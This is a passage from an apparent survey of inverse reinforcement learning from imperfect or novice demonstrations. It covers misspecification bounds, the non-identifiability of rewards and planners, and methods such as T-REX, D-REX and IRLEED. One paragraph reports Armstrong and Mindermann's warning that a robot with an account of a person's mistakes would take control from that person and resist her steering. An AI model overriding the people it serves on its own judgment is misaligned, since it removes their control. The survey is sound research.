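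They explain the result for discounting with three states, where an agent can go straight from the first to the last or stop at the middle one. Suppose stopping gives the teacher 945 units of reward at once and takes away 1,000 one step later. Her discount factor is 0.94, so the later loss counts as 940 and she gains 5 by stopping. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and can explain her choice with a reward of 5 for stopping and no later loss. A robot that plans with this learned reward and a discount factor of 0.95 will stop, although under her true reward the later loss would then count as 950 and stopping would lose 5.

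A later cost of 10 instead of 1,000 would have produced an error of 0.1 instead of 10. If the discount factors differed by only 0.001, a later cost of 10,000 would produce an error of 10. Unless the rewards are bounded, any mismatch can cause a reversal if a later reward or cost is large enough.

Skalse and Abate illustrate false beliefs about dynamics with a grid that may or may not be slippery. On the slippery grid, an agent that chooses to go right is equally likely to move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work the same way. On the dry grid, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses. The reward depends on the resulting movement. The following numbers have the property that Skalse and Abate describe.

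| Resulting movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery grid, both rewards give an average of 1 for choosing right, −1 for choosing left and 0 for choosing up or down. A teacher who believes the grid is slippery therefore behaves the same way under both. On the dry grid, going right is best under the first reward and going left is best under the second. If the learner assumes the teacher knows the grid is dry, it infers that she wants to go right, even if she has the second reward and wants to go left.

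If the teacher believes the chance of slipping is only 1 per cent, the same reversal requires diagonal movements worth 199 instead of 2. Few people would have such a reward, but a guarantee for every possible reward must include it.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed policy. If a slight change in the reward changes the policy only slightly, as in the Boltzmann model, a tiny error in the policy can move the inferred reward by any STARC distance short of 1. For example, a Boltzmann teacher with $\beta = 1$ takes a route 50.25 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than the alternative, and 49.75 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. Even after 40,000 choices, either figure would be only about one standard error from an even split.

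Ruling out very small rewards doesn't help. A designer could require every candidate reward to have a certain overall size, but potential shaping can bring a reward up to that size without affecting how the teacher ranks policies. The reward would then contain large positive and negative amounts that cancel out, and the teacher would still be almost indifferent between policies.

### Why the conclusions differ

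The two analyses differ partly in how much weight they give to errors about a teacher who is almost indifferent. If the teacher values one route 0.01 units more than another and the robot infers the reverse, the robot loses 0.01 units each time it chooses between them. Squared distance treats this as a small error, while STARC treats it as the largest possible error because the robot has the whole ranking backwards. Squared distance is more informative if the units also matter outside this problem, for instance when the robot has other tasks with much more at stake. STARC is more informative if the robot will only ever choose between these two routes, because it then loses everything it could have gained.

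A more important difference is which rewards the learner considers. In the three-state example, the learner could add 0.95 units to the immediate gain and 1 unit to the later cost without changing how well the reward fits. The fit is flat in that direction, so $c$ is zero and the optimistic bound doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that exactly one reward fits the data best. They regard ambiguity between equally well-fitting rewards as a separate problem from misspecification. Skalse and Abate object that several rewards fit equally well in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues don't show whether strong log-concavity is typical. Skalse and Abate build their counterexamples from the rewards that these assumptions exclude.

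Skalse and Abate also ask for a stronger guarantee than Hong and colleagues, who average over the datasets a particular teacher might produce and whose constant depends on the problem. Skalse and Abate require one limit on the error that holds for every reward the teacher might have, so a single bad pair of rewards breaks the guarantee, even if that pair is implausible. They acknowledge that this is a worst-case standard and suggest a more forgiving one. If the true reward has a 95 per cent chance of belonging to some set of likely rewards, and the learner chooses only from that set, then a guarantee for the set holds with at least 95 per cent probability.

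Restricting the rewards can remove the counterexamples. If only one transition in the environment can earn a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. In the bridge example, if the designer knows that a successful delivery is worth at most 10 units more than a failed one, a mistake of one percentage point can shift the inferred preference for the detour by no more than 0.1.

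The restriction must not exclude the true reward, however, and Skalse and Abate warn that it is hard to be sure of this. A robot with too few features will attribute a push to the wrong one, as happened when the teacher moved the mug away from her body. Allowing more features makes that mistake less likely but leaves more ways to change the reward without changing how well it fits the data.

The optimistic account seems closer to what a designer should expect when mistakes are small and there are only a few features with bounded values. Demonstrations can't justify that confidence without these restrictions. Neither account is reassuring about beginners, whose behaviour may be far from the model. A theorem about small mismatches doesn't help with a difference as large as that between 8 and 88 per cent at the bridge, or with the worst cases of choice set misspecification, in which the teacher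 lacks the best option. Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously and examining the learned rewards carefully.

### What more demonstrations cannot correct

A teacher's errors can put a lower limit on the learner's error, no matter how much data there is. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies a learner that watches the same teacher under several dynamics, so that the inferred reward will also work under others. The main results assume a teacher who perfectly maximises reward plus entropy, with a known amount of randomness. An appendix considers a teacher who acts on a slightly wrong reward.

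Under any of the available dynamics, the shortfall of the policy learned from $n$ rounds of demonstrations is then, up to constant factors, at most

$$\text{an estimation error that shrinks roughly as } \tfrac{1}{n} \;+\; \varepsilon_{\text{mis}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ is the teacher's own largest shortfall under those dynamics, measured by the true reward. The first term vanishes with more data, but the second stays the same. As demonstrations accumulate, the learner identifies the reward on which the teacher acts, and its policy converges to the teacher's, mistakes included.

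The result covers only very small mistakes. The distance between the teacher's true reward and the one she acts on, multiplied by a constant, must be at most 1. This constant grows with the square of the task's length. With the settings in Villin and colleagues' experiments, where a task has 100 steps, the constant is 202,000, so the teacher may be wrong by at most about 0.000005 on rewards that can have a size of up to 1.

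The teacher must also act on the same wrong reward under all dynamics. The woman who misjudged the bridge doesn't meet this condition, because she acts as if she likes the detour only where there is a bridge.

Villin and colleagues also find that assuming the wrong amount of randomness causes a loss that increases with the square of the relative error. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong $\beta$ leaves the ranking of policies intact, because Villin and colleagues evaluate a robot that remains as random as the learner assumed the teacher to be. The scale of the reward affects that robot's behaviour, whereas a robot that fully optimises the reward behaves the same at any scale.

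A robot that fully optimises the reward it has inferred can do better or worse than its teacher. If the teacher's most frequent action is always the best one, the robot takes that action every time and avoids the teacher's slips. At the bridge, the woman takes the detour on 88 per cent of trips and loses an average of 2.2 units per trip, but a robot that has inferred that she likes the detour takes it every time and loses 2.5.

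## Telling a teacher's mistakes from the teacher's goals

The woman at the bridge misled the learner because its model of her left out her false belief. Modelling a specific bias can correct such an error, but only if someone knows in advance which bias to include, and beginners make mistakes that nobody has listed. A more ambitious learner would try to infer both the mistakes and the reward from the same behaviour.

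### Five readings of one novice

Suppose a novice steers a robot arm carrying a mug past a laptop many times, and she always wants to avoid the laptop. She always steers around it when it is on her left, but always passes over it when it is on her right, because she hasn't yet learned to steer the arm around things on that side.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and $p$ is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, false beliefs and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. At least five pairs are compatible with the novice's policy.

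| Reading | Reward | How she chooses | Route of a robot that maximises this reward (laptop on left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 for going round, 0 for going over | best action on the left, worst on the right | round / round |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternative | always the best action | round / over |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternative | always the worst action | over / round |
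| Indifferent | 0 for everything | the same way whatever the reward | any |
| Intended, reversed | −1 for going round, 0 for going over | worst action on the left, best on the right | over / over |

All five predict her behaviour perfectly, yet they lead to every possible combination of routes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

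A Bayesian learner runs into the same difficulty. The probability of the behaviour under a given reward is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

which has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, a prior over planners. The behaviour can't supply it. Every compatible pair gives the observed policy a probability of 1, so the odds between two such pairs stay wherever the prior put them.

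A robot can't protect itself by acting cautiously either. If it goes round the laptop on both sides, it loses nothing under the intended reward but 2 units under the reversed one. If it copies the novice, it loses 1 under each. For any behaviour, the two losses add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1, half of the greatest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever policy a robot follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half the greatest loss possible for any policy under any reward.

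### Why more data does not settle the matter

The argument assumes that the learner knows the novice's policy exactly, so observing the novice longer in the same environments would add nothing. Observing new environments helps if the teacher is known to be rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent, the inferred reward is guaranteed to transfer, even if the data do not fully identify it. New environments do not solve the problem when the planner is unknown, because someone who maximises $R$ and someone who minimises $-R$ act identically in every environment.

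*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves a related result about people who use AI systems. If a user's bias is of a fixed kind, it can be impossible to tell biased and unbiased users in different environments apart from their actions alone, however long they are observed. But the learner can tell them apart when the bias depends on the user's beliefs, as confirmation bias does, by intervening with a block of zero rewards. This resembles how Reddy and colleagues used tasks with known goals to learn what people believed about a game's physics, since a zero reward is also known.

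In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano (2015) reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

Christiano argues that even a perfectly accurate model of a person can only reproduce what the person does, although in most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one. To do better than the person, a machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard, and measuring predictive accuracy doesn't show which is which. The main part of the problem is therefore modelling the person's errors, and he doubts that writing down such a model would be any easier than modelling human behaviour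 completely.

Christiano is considering future systems that must outperform the best human experts. The difficulty arises much sooner when the teacher is a novice, because even an ordinary household robot has to do better than the person who taught it. He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Carrying coffee is also a narrow task, but neither assumption holds for a novice teacher.

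### Accurate predictions from a wrong reward

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A learner that infers the goal could predict all of them, but a small mistake about how the work leads to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99 per cent. A designer who chooses between these learners by accuracy may therefore pick the one with the wrong reward.

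Observing the person in a different situation would expose this error. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the person would take it, but a learner that had inferred a love of boring work would predict that they wouldn't. Steinhardt and Evans also give a case in which new situations don't help. Bob smokes and would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the risk or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking predicts his choices well across a wide range of hypothetical situations. People may still judge that he doesn't value smoking, but they base this on their knowledge of addiction.

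Allowing for more kinds of mistake helps if they include the kind the teacher makes. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumed noisy optimality was very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she finished it, the learner attributed the whole delay to noise, and its estimate returned almost to its starting point. A learner that also considered hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

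One suggestion is to give more weight to choices people make after reflection, for example after taking advice or trying out the options. A similar rule for novices would give more weight to what they do after practice. Both rules could be sensible, but they are assumptions about which behaviour reveals a person's values, and no record of behaviour could confirm them.

### Why simplicity does not help

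When several theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The anti-rational reading of the novice looks contrived, so one might hope that this rule would exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. No compatible pair can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour. The three extreme readings need hardly anything more than the program itself:

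- The indifferent reading adds an instruction to ignore the reward.
- The fully rational reading adds a rule that gives 1 unit for whatever the program does, and an instruction to take the action with the highest reward.
- The fully anti-rational reading adds two minus signs to the rational one.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish the intended reading from its reverse, which differs only in the sign of the reward and a matching change in the planner. The programs for the two readings are nearly the same length, so the learner remains undecided between opposite rewards.

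Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a real person is much longer than the extreme readings. If it needed 100 more bits, a prior that halves the probability with each extra bit would favour each extreme reading over it by $2^{100}$ to 1. They argue for the conjecture informally. A full account would have to say how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the account would need to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and change their minds when someone argues with them, so any account contains choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. Finally, nobody has yet found a simple way to derive a sensible account from behaviour.

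The conjecture is more plausible for a whole person than for our novice, because the intended interpretation of the novice is short. The proved results also depend on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language that gives the right pair a one-character name, but they would already need to know which pair is right.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Counting running time as well as length doesn't penalise the indifferent reading, which runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity permits the indifferent reading, and limiting only the planner's complexity permits the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a learner could then treat the person as indifferent in some situations and fully rational in others, and adjust the mixture until the complexities matched.

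### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that it can't deduce from observation. Standard inverse reinforcement learning already makes one by assuming that the teacher is roughly rational. That assumption leads the learner to conclude that the novice with the mug wants to pass over laptops on her right.

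Other assumptions work better. If the learner assumes that the teacher wants the same thing whichever side the laptop is on, only three readings remain: the intended one, its reverse, and the one in which she is indifferent. If it also assumes that people generally don't want coffee above their laptops, only the intended reading remains. Assuming instead that she is right more often than wrong would not distinguish the intended reading from its reverse, because under either reading she acts well on one side and badly on the other.

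People constantly judge whether someone's action was a mistake or reflected their goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions, and they hope that a few of these, combined with enough data, would let a learner work out the rest. But people's judgments also differ across cultures and change with the order of the questions, so the shared assumptions may not extend far beyond familiar cases.

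Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a different approach, which is to examine how someone reaches a decision. For example, a poker player with a strong hand might stay in the game against a confident opponent. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. These exactly opposite rewards lead to the same action. If she were a computer program, reading the code could reveal which calculation she made, provided that a variable called "probability of winning" really represented that probability. For a person, someone would have to find the corresponding quantities in the brain.

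A robot that has an account of a person's mistakes also has a reason to overrule that person. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them. With the intended reading, our robot will resist when the novice steers over the laptop, as she would want it to, but with the reversed reading it will resist when she steers correctly.

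### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tested whether modest assumptions are enough in practice. They assumed that a teacher plans the same way in similar environments, and added either the assumption that the learner knows the reward in some tasks or the assumption that the teacher is close to optimal.

The planner is a value iteration network, a neural network built to approximate repeated Bellman updates. Its weights determine how it plans, so training can make it plan like a biased teacher. In tasks with known rewards, the learner adjusts the weights until the network reproduces the teacher's policies. In a new task with an unknown reward, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts its estimate of the reward until the network reproduces the teacher's policy.

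When the rewards were unknown, the learner first trained the network on simulated optimal behaviour, which built in the assumption that the teacher was nearly optimal. It then adjusted the network's weights and the rewards together to fit the biased teacher's behaviour.

The tests used 14-by-14 grids with seven squares of non-zero reward. Of the first six simulated teachers, one was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about the most likely outcome of a move, one was underconfident about it, and two were different kinds of hyperbolic discounter. Six more used the same planning methods with Boltzmann noise added. The learner received 8,000 complete policies. When some rewards were known, it used the 7,000 policies with known rewards to learn the planner, and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The score is the true reward that a robot earns by planning with the inferred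 reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Learner | Teachers without noise | Teachers with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal teacher | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational teacher | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near-optimal and then adapts | 87% | 86% |
| The same, without the near-optimal start | 3% | 3% |
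| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 96% | 48% |

(The averages for the two groups of teachers follow from the individual results that Shah and colleagues report.)

Learning the planner helped most when the teachers were noisy hyperbolic discounters. For these teachers, learning it from tasks with known rewards raised the score to about 99 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent for the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality. With noise-free teachers, learning the planner was on average no better than assuming optimality. Shah and colleagues suggest that such teachers usually still reach the best square, and that a robot that knows which square is best can score well without knowing much else about the reward.

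The network also plans less accurately than an exact method. With an optimal teacher, the exact planner scored 98 per cent and the learned planners scored about 87. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the teacher's bias. Their results support this only for teachers without noise. With noisy teachers, the exact planner fell to 48 per cent because it assumed too little noise, and they did not test an exact planner that assumed the right amount.

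The fifth row of the table shows that when nothing fixes the planner, a network can learn to predict the teacher without learning what the teacher wants. For an optimal teacher, this network predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, better than any other learner, yet a robot using its inferred reward earned 3 per cent of the maximum. With the exact planner, the learner predicted 26 per cent of actions, but a robot using its inferred reward earned 98 per cent. Accuracy is an imperfect measure here because several actions are often equally good, but we would expect this reversal from Christiano's argument.

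A beginner with a robot arm is unlikely to be close to optimal, so the version with known rewards seems more suitable. It assumes that the beginner makes the same mistakes in the new tasks as in the known ones, which Shah and colleagues consider a strong assumption because people's biases may differ between tasks. A person also could not supply 7,000 complete policies.

### Mistakes that persist

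The standard Boltzmann model treats each action as a fresh draw, so a mistake today tells the learner nothing about tomorrow. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, suppose instead that a person draws a whole policy and keeps it:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return. Better policies are still exponentially more likely, but a person who happens to have a poor one goes on making the same mistakes. By watching the person, the learner can find out which policy it is.

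They illustrate this with a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the short route is worth 3 units more and $\beta = 1$. The standard model gives the long route a 5 per cent probability on the fifth day, just as on the first. Suppose instead that the commuter has one of three policies, which take the long route on 5, 50 or 95 per cent of days, and that $J$ counts one day's reward. The probability of the long route is then 18 per cent on the first day and rises to 85 per cent by the fifth.

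To apply the idea to larger problems, Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a random vector as an extra input, so each vector produces a different policy. They reward the network for policies that earn a high return and differ from one another. The learner then predicts a person's next actions from their earlier ones.

The new model was tested on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann rationality model predicted people's actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on many recordings of other players, although it learned each player's habits only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. A computer partner trained with the new model also worked better with a simulated human than one trained with the Boltzmann model.

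In all these tests, the model was given the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan expect that a better model of behaviour will lead to better reward inference, but they leave this to future work. The commuter example illustrates how inference might improve. Suppose the learner initially considers each route equally likely to be the one worth 3 units more. After the commuter takes the long route for four days, the standard model gives odds of more than 160,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. The model with persistent policies gives odds of 12 to 1, and further days on the same route can never raise them above 15 to 1. A recurring mistake no longer counts as fresh evidence each time, so other evidence about the commuter's goals could outweigh it.

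The learner still favours the wrong reward, because a habit and a preference produce the same journeys. Laidlaw and Dragan also point out that the model assumes people are probably close to optimal and that it may perform badly when someone is not, so it is doubtful whether it suits beginners.

### Behaviour labelled with its reward

A learner can also be trained to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without solving a planning problem. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues train a network on many tasks whose rewards are already known. For each task, the network receives recordings of behaviour and a separate set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network summarises the behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. The trained network can then predict rewards from new behaviour.

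A proof shows that with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the predictions converge to the average reward given the behaviour, and that a robot maximising this average earns the highest average reward possible given only that behaviour. Suppose nine out of ten people in the training data who passed over the laptop valued going round it at +1, and the tenth valued it at −1. The network would then predict +0.8 for going round, even though its input shows a person passing over the laptop.

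This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the labels provide information about the teacher's goals that behaviour alone can't. The guarantee also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training data. If the training data came from experts, and nine out of ten of them had passed over the laptop on purpose, the prediction for the same novice would be −0.8.

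Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot-arm tasks, where reaching the goal scored 1 and getting no closer to it scored 0. In a task that required picking up and placing an object, the simulated teacher only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. The robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the teacher scored 0 or less. Consistent mistakes, such as always reaching towards the mirror image of the goal, did less harm than heavy random noise, because the network can learn to reverse them.

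On Shah and colleagues' grids, a version that received complete policies scored close to the maximum with every type of teacher and always at least matched their planner trained on known rewards. The performance they lost to approximate planning was therefore a limitation of their method, not of learning from known rewards in general.

The amount of labelling is a more serious limitation. The standard robot experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states, or 12.8 million labels. When the simulated teacher circled a wrong position, using only 80 tasks with 100 labels each lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.50 for reaching and from 0.78 to 0.02 for picking and placing. The robot sometimes earned a high inferred reward without doing the task if the labelled states left out regions it might explore.

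### Where the labels could come from

In these experiments the labels came from the simulator, whose designers had written the rewards. With human teachers, researchers can assign a goal and record how each person pursues it, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate $\beta$. This works for a task like carrying coffee, if participants accept the goal and make the same mistakes they would make pursuing their own. It can't supply labels for goals that nobody knows how to write down, such as what a city's residents want from a new city plan.

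Schwarzer and colleagues mention occasional annotations, comparisons and facial expressions as possible sources of labels, and describe their use as an open problem. If the labels come from comparisons, raters who can't judge what they compare can introduce errors, which the network will learn to reproduce. Specialists could instead watch the novices and label what each was trying to do, but those labels would depend on the specialists' own assumptions about which actions were mistakes.

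## Algorithms for learning from imperfect demonstrations

Algorithms for learning from imperfect demonstrations don't assume that the teacher is an expert. They need something to replace that assumption, because they can't distinguish a teacher's mistakes from the teacher's goals using behaviour alone. Some use a different assumption about how people err. Others use judgments that non-experts can make. Few people could label thousands of states with their rewards, but many can tell which of two runs went better, or that a run failed.

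### Ranked demonstrations

Someone who can't yet carry coffee steadily with a robot arm may still see which of her attempts were better. For example, she might make four attempts and rank them.

| Rank | Spills | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 |
| 4 (worst) | 3 | 60 |

If her reward is a weighted sum of spills and seconds, the top three ranks show that she would take ten extra seconds to avoid a spill. The bottom two show that she prefers the faster run when the spills are equal. She would therefore prefer a 40-second run with no spills to any of the four, although she never came close to one herself. A learner that matched her average behaviour would aim for 2.25 spills in 52.5 seconds.

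Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation). They train a neural network $r_\theta$ to give the better run of each pair the higher total reward, by minimising

$$\sum_{(\tau,\,\tau')} \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(G_\theta(\tau) - G_\theta(\tau')\big)\Big),$$

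where $G_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward that the network gives to run $\tau$, and the teacher ranked $\tau'$ above $\tau$ in each pair. This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to the teacher's own runs. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then optimises the learned reward. A reward of zero everywhere, which makes any demonstration look optimal, can't explain a ranking. The learner also needs no record of the teacher's actions, and it doesn't have to solve a planning problem each time it adjusts the reward.

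A few runs give only a few pairs to compare, so Brown and colleagues cut the runs into short fragments and label each pair of fragments by the ranks of the runs they came from. Some labels can therefore be wrong, as when a clean fragment of a bad run is ranked below a fragment of a good run that contains a spill. The method relies on these errors averaging out over thousands of pairs.

T-REX requires teachers to judge how well a task was done, rather than do it well themselves. This is reasonable for carrying coffee, where anyone can see a spill, but not for tasks where the teacher's ratings would also be unreliable.

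Brown and colleagues report that T-REX often earned more than twice the reward of the best demonstration in simulated robot tasks and Atari games. In the robot tests, the demonstrations came from policies saved at intervals during training and were ranked by their true returns. A beginner's ranking would be less accurate, but Brown and colleagues found that the method tolerates considerable ranking noise.

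They also got good results without anyone ranking the runs, by treating a learner's later runs as better than its earlier ones. This could suit someone practising with a robot arm, if practice improves everything she cares about. If she gets faster but spills more, the robot will learn to hurry, because her later runs are treated as better.

Kim and colleagues show with a small example that even correct comparisons can lead to the wrong reward. A learner has to divide one unit of reward among three routes. One teacher always takes the best route, two nearly always take the middling one, and a fourth always takes the worst. The learner is told only that each of the first three teachers did better than the fourth. Maximum likelihood then gives the whole unit to the middling route, because two of the three comparisons mainly support it.

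This example leaves out the comparisons between the best teacher and the two middling ones, which a full ranking would include. If the middling teachers take the best route 5 per cent of the time, adding those two comparisons moves the whole unit to the best route. But some gaps in a ranking can't be filled, because nobody can rank one teacher above another if they are equally good overall but at different things.

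### Rankings made by adding noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for a human ranking. Its method, D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations. It then runs this policy several times at each of several increasing noise levels and ranks the runs with less noise above those with more. T-REX learns a reward from this ranking. The method assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that more noise always makes the policy perform worse.

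The novice wanted a clean run but spilled the coffee 40 per cent of the time, so maximum likelihood inferred that spills hardly matter to her. If the arm spills 95 per cent of the time when it moves at random, spills become more frequent as the noise increases, so D-REX infers that she wants to avoid them. D-REX gives no weight to a feature that is equally common at every noise level.

The same reasoning fails when the teacher's error is systematic. Another novice couldn't steer round the laptop and moved the arm over it in nine runs out of ten. If random movement takes the arm over the laptop only half the time, adding noise makes this mistake rarer. D-REX assumes that noise makes performance worse, so it infers that she wants the arm to pass over laptops. Noise improves her performance here, but the learner can't detect this without information about what she wants.

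Brown and colleagues also give a condition under which a robot is certain to do better than its teacher. With a reward that is linear in the features and weights of limited size, it is enough that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert \epsilon \rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the gap between the best possible return and the average return of the demonstrations. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the feature counts of the robot's policy and those of the best policy, and $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. If that error is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.95, the last term is 0.4. At a discount factor of 0.99 it is 2, so the teacher must be much worse for the condition to hold. Because a bad teacher is easier to outperform, the condition is easiest to meet when the teacher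 is bad, and a robot that meets it may still perform poorly.

The D-REX paper also proves that each randomly chosen, correct comparison halves the volume of possible rewards on average, so seven comparisons would remove about 99 per cent of it. This result explains why rankings are attractive, but D-REX's comparisons aren't random, because they all come from policies between the copied behaviour and pure noise. In simulated robot tasks and Atari games, D-REX nevertheless outperformed standard imitation methods and could do significantly better than the demonstrator.

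A successor called SSRR estimates how performance falls as noise increases, instead of using only the order of the noise levels. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) reports a correlation of about 0.95 between the learned and true rewards, compared with about 0.75 for earlier work. Policies trained on the learned reward improved on the demonstration by about 200 per cent, and a real robot played table tennis significantly better than the person who taught it. The table tennis test is closer to learning from a human novice than most tests in this literature, though errors of timing or aim are also the kind that random noise makes worse.

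Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, who developed SSRR, soon found problems with using noise to generate bad examples. Their paper *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) points out that the damage depends on where the noise occurs. A jolt in an empty part of the room may do nothing, whereas the same jolt above the laptop ruins the run. They also argue that noisy runs cover only a limited range of bad behaviour. Their alternative method degrades behaviour systematically, and the rewards it learned correlated with the true ones at least as well as those from an existing method.

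*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also objects that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in complex domains. It criticises T-REX and D-REX for fixing the reward before they train a policy, because the policy may then reach states that the demonstrations never covered, where the reward is unreliable. The paper argues these points without testing them, but the novice at the laptop shows that the concern about noise can arise even in a simple task.

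### Failed demonstrations

Labeling demonstrations as successes or failures takes less effort from the teacher than ranking them all. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) uses such labels. Brown and colleagues describe the method as looking for a policy whose feature counts match those of the successful demonstrations but not those of the failed ones. It assumes that the reward is linear in known features.

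Suppose the clean runs and the spilled runs are equally long, but the arm jerks twice in an average clean run and five times in an average spilled one. A learner trained only on the clean runs might conclude that the teacher wants two jerks. The spilled runs are evidence that jerks are bad, but they give no reason to change the weight on length. Keeping the spilled runs also preserves the novice's error rate.

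A label for a whole run can't show which part of it went wrong. If the novice steers perfectly until the last second and then knocks the mug over, the perfect steering counts as part of a failure. Labels also can't expose a defect that successes and failures share. If she moves the mug over the laptop in every run, and success means only that the coffee arrives, comparing successes with failures can't show that the mug should avoid the laptop.

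Other methods need even more help, or better teachers. Brown and colleagues mention one by Grollman and Billard (2011) in which someone must also sort the failures by hand into those that overshoot the goal and those that fall short. Methods that detect bad demonstrations without labels need most of the demonstrations to come from experts, because they treat unusual behaviour as suspect, and an expert's behaviour is unusual in a group made up mainly of beginners.

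### Estimating each teacher's skill

When several people teach a robot, the designer usually knows who gave which demonstration. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) describes ILEED, a method that needs only this information besides the demonstrations themselves. ILEED learns a policy by imitation while estimating how skilled each person is in each state, so it can imitate one person's steering and another's grip. Policies learned this way outperformed those of other imitation methods.

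ILEED treats every teacher as a noisy version of the same expert, so in a given state one teacher can be worse than another only by being noisier. It may therefore treat a mistake that most teachers share as skill. Because it copies actions directly, it also ignores how they affect later states.

Beliaev and Pedarsani extended the idea to reward learning in IRLEED. As in their model of accuracy and precision, teacher $i$ acts on a reward with weights $\theta + \epsilon_i$, where $\theta$ is the reward that everyone shares and $\epsilon_i$ is that person's bias, and chooses with precision $\beta_i$. The learner fits all three by maximum likelihood. If $\Delta_i$ stands for the teacher's average feature counts minus those the model predicts, the gradients are

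$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \beta_i \Delta_i, \qquad \nabla_{\epsilon_i} \mathcal{L} = \beta_i \Delta_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \beta_i} = (\theta + \epsilon_i)^\top \Delta_i.$$

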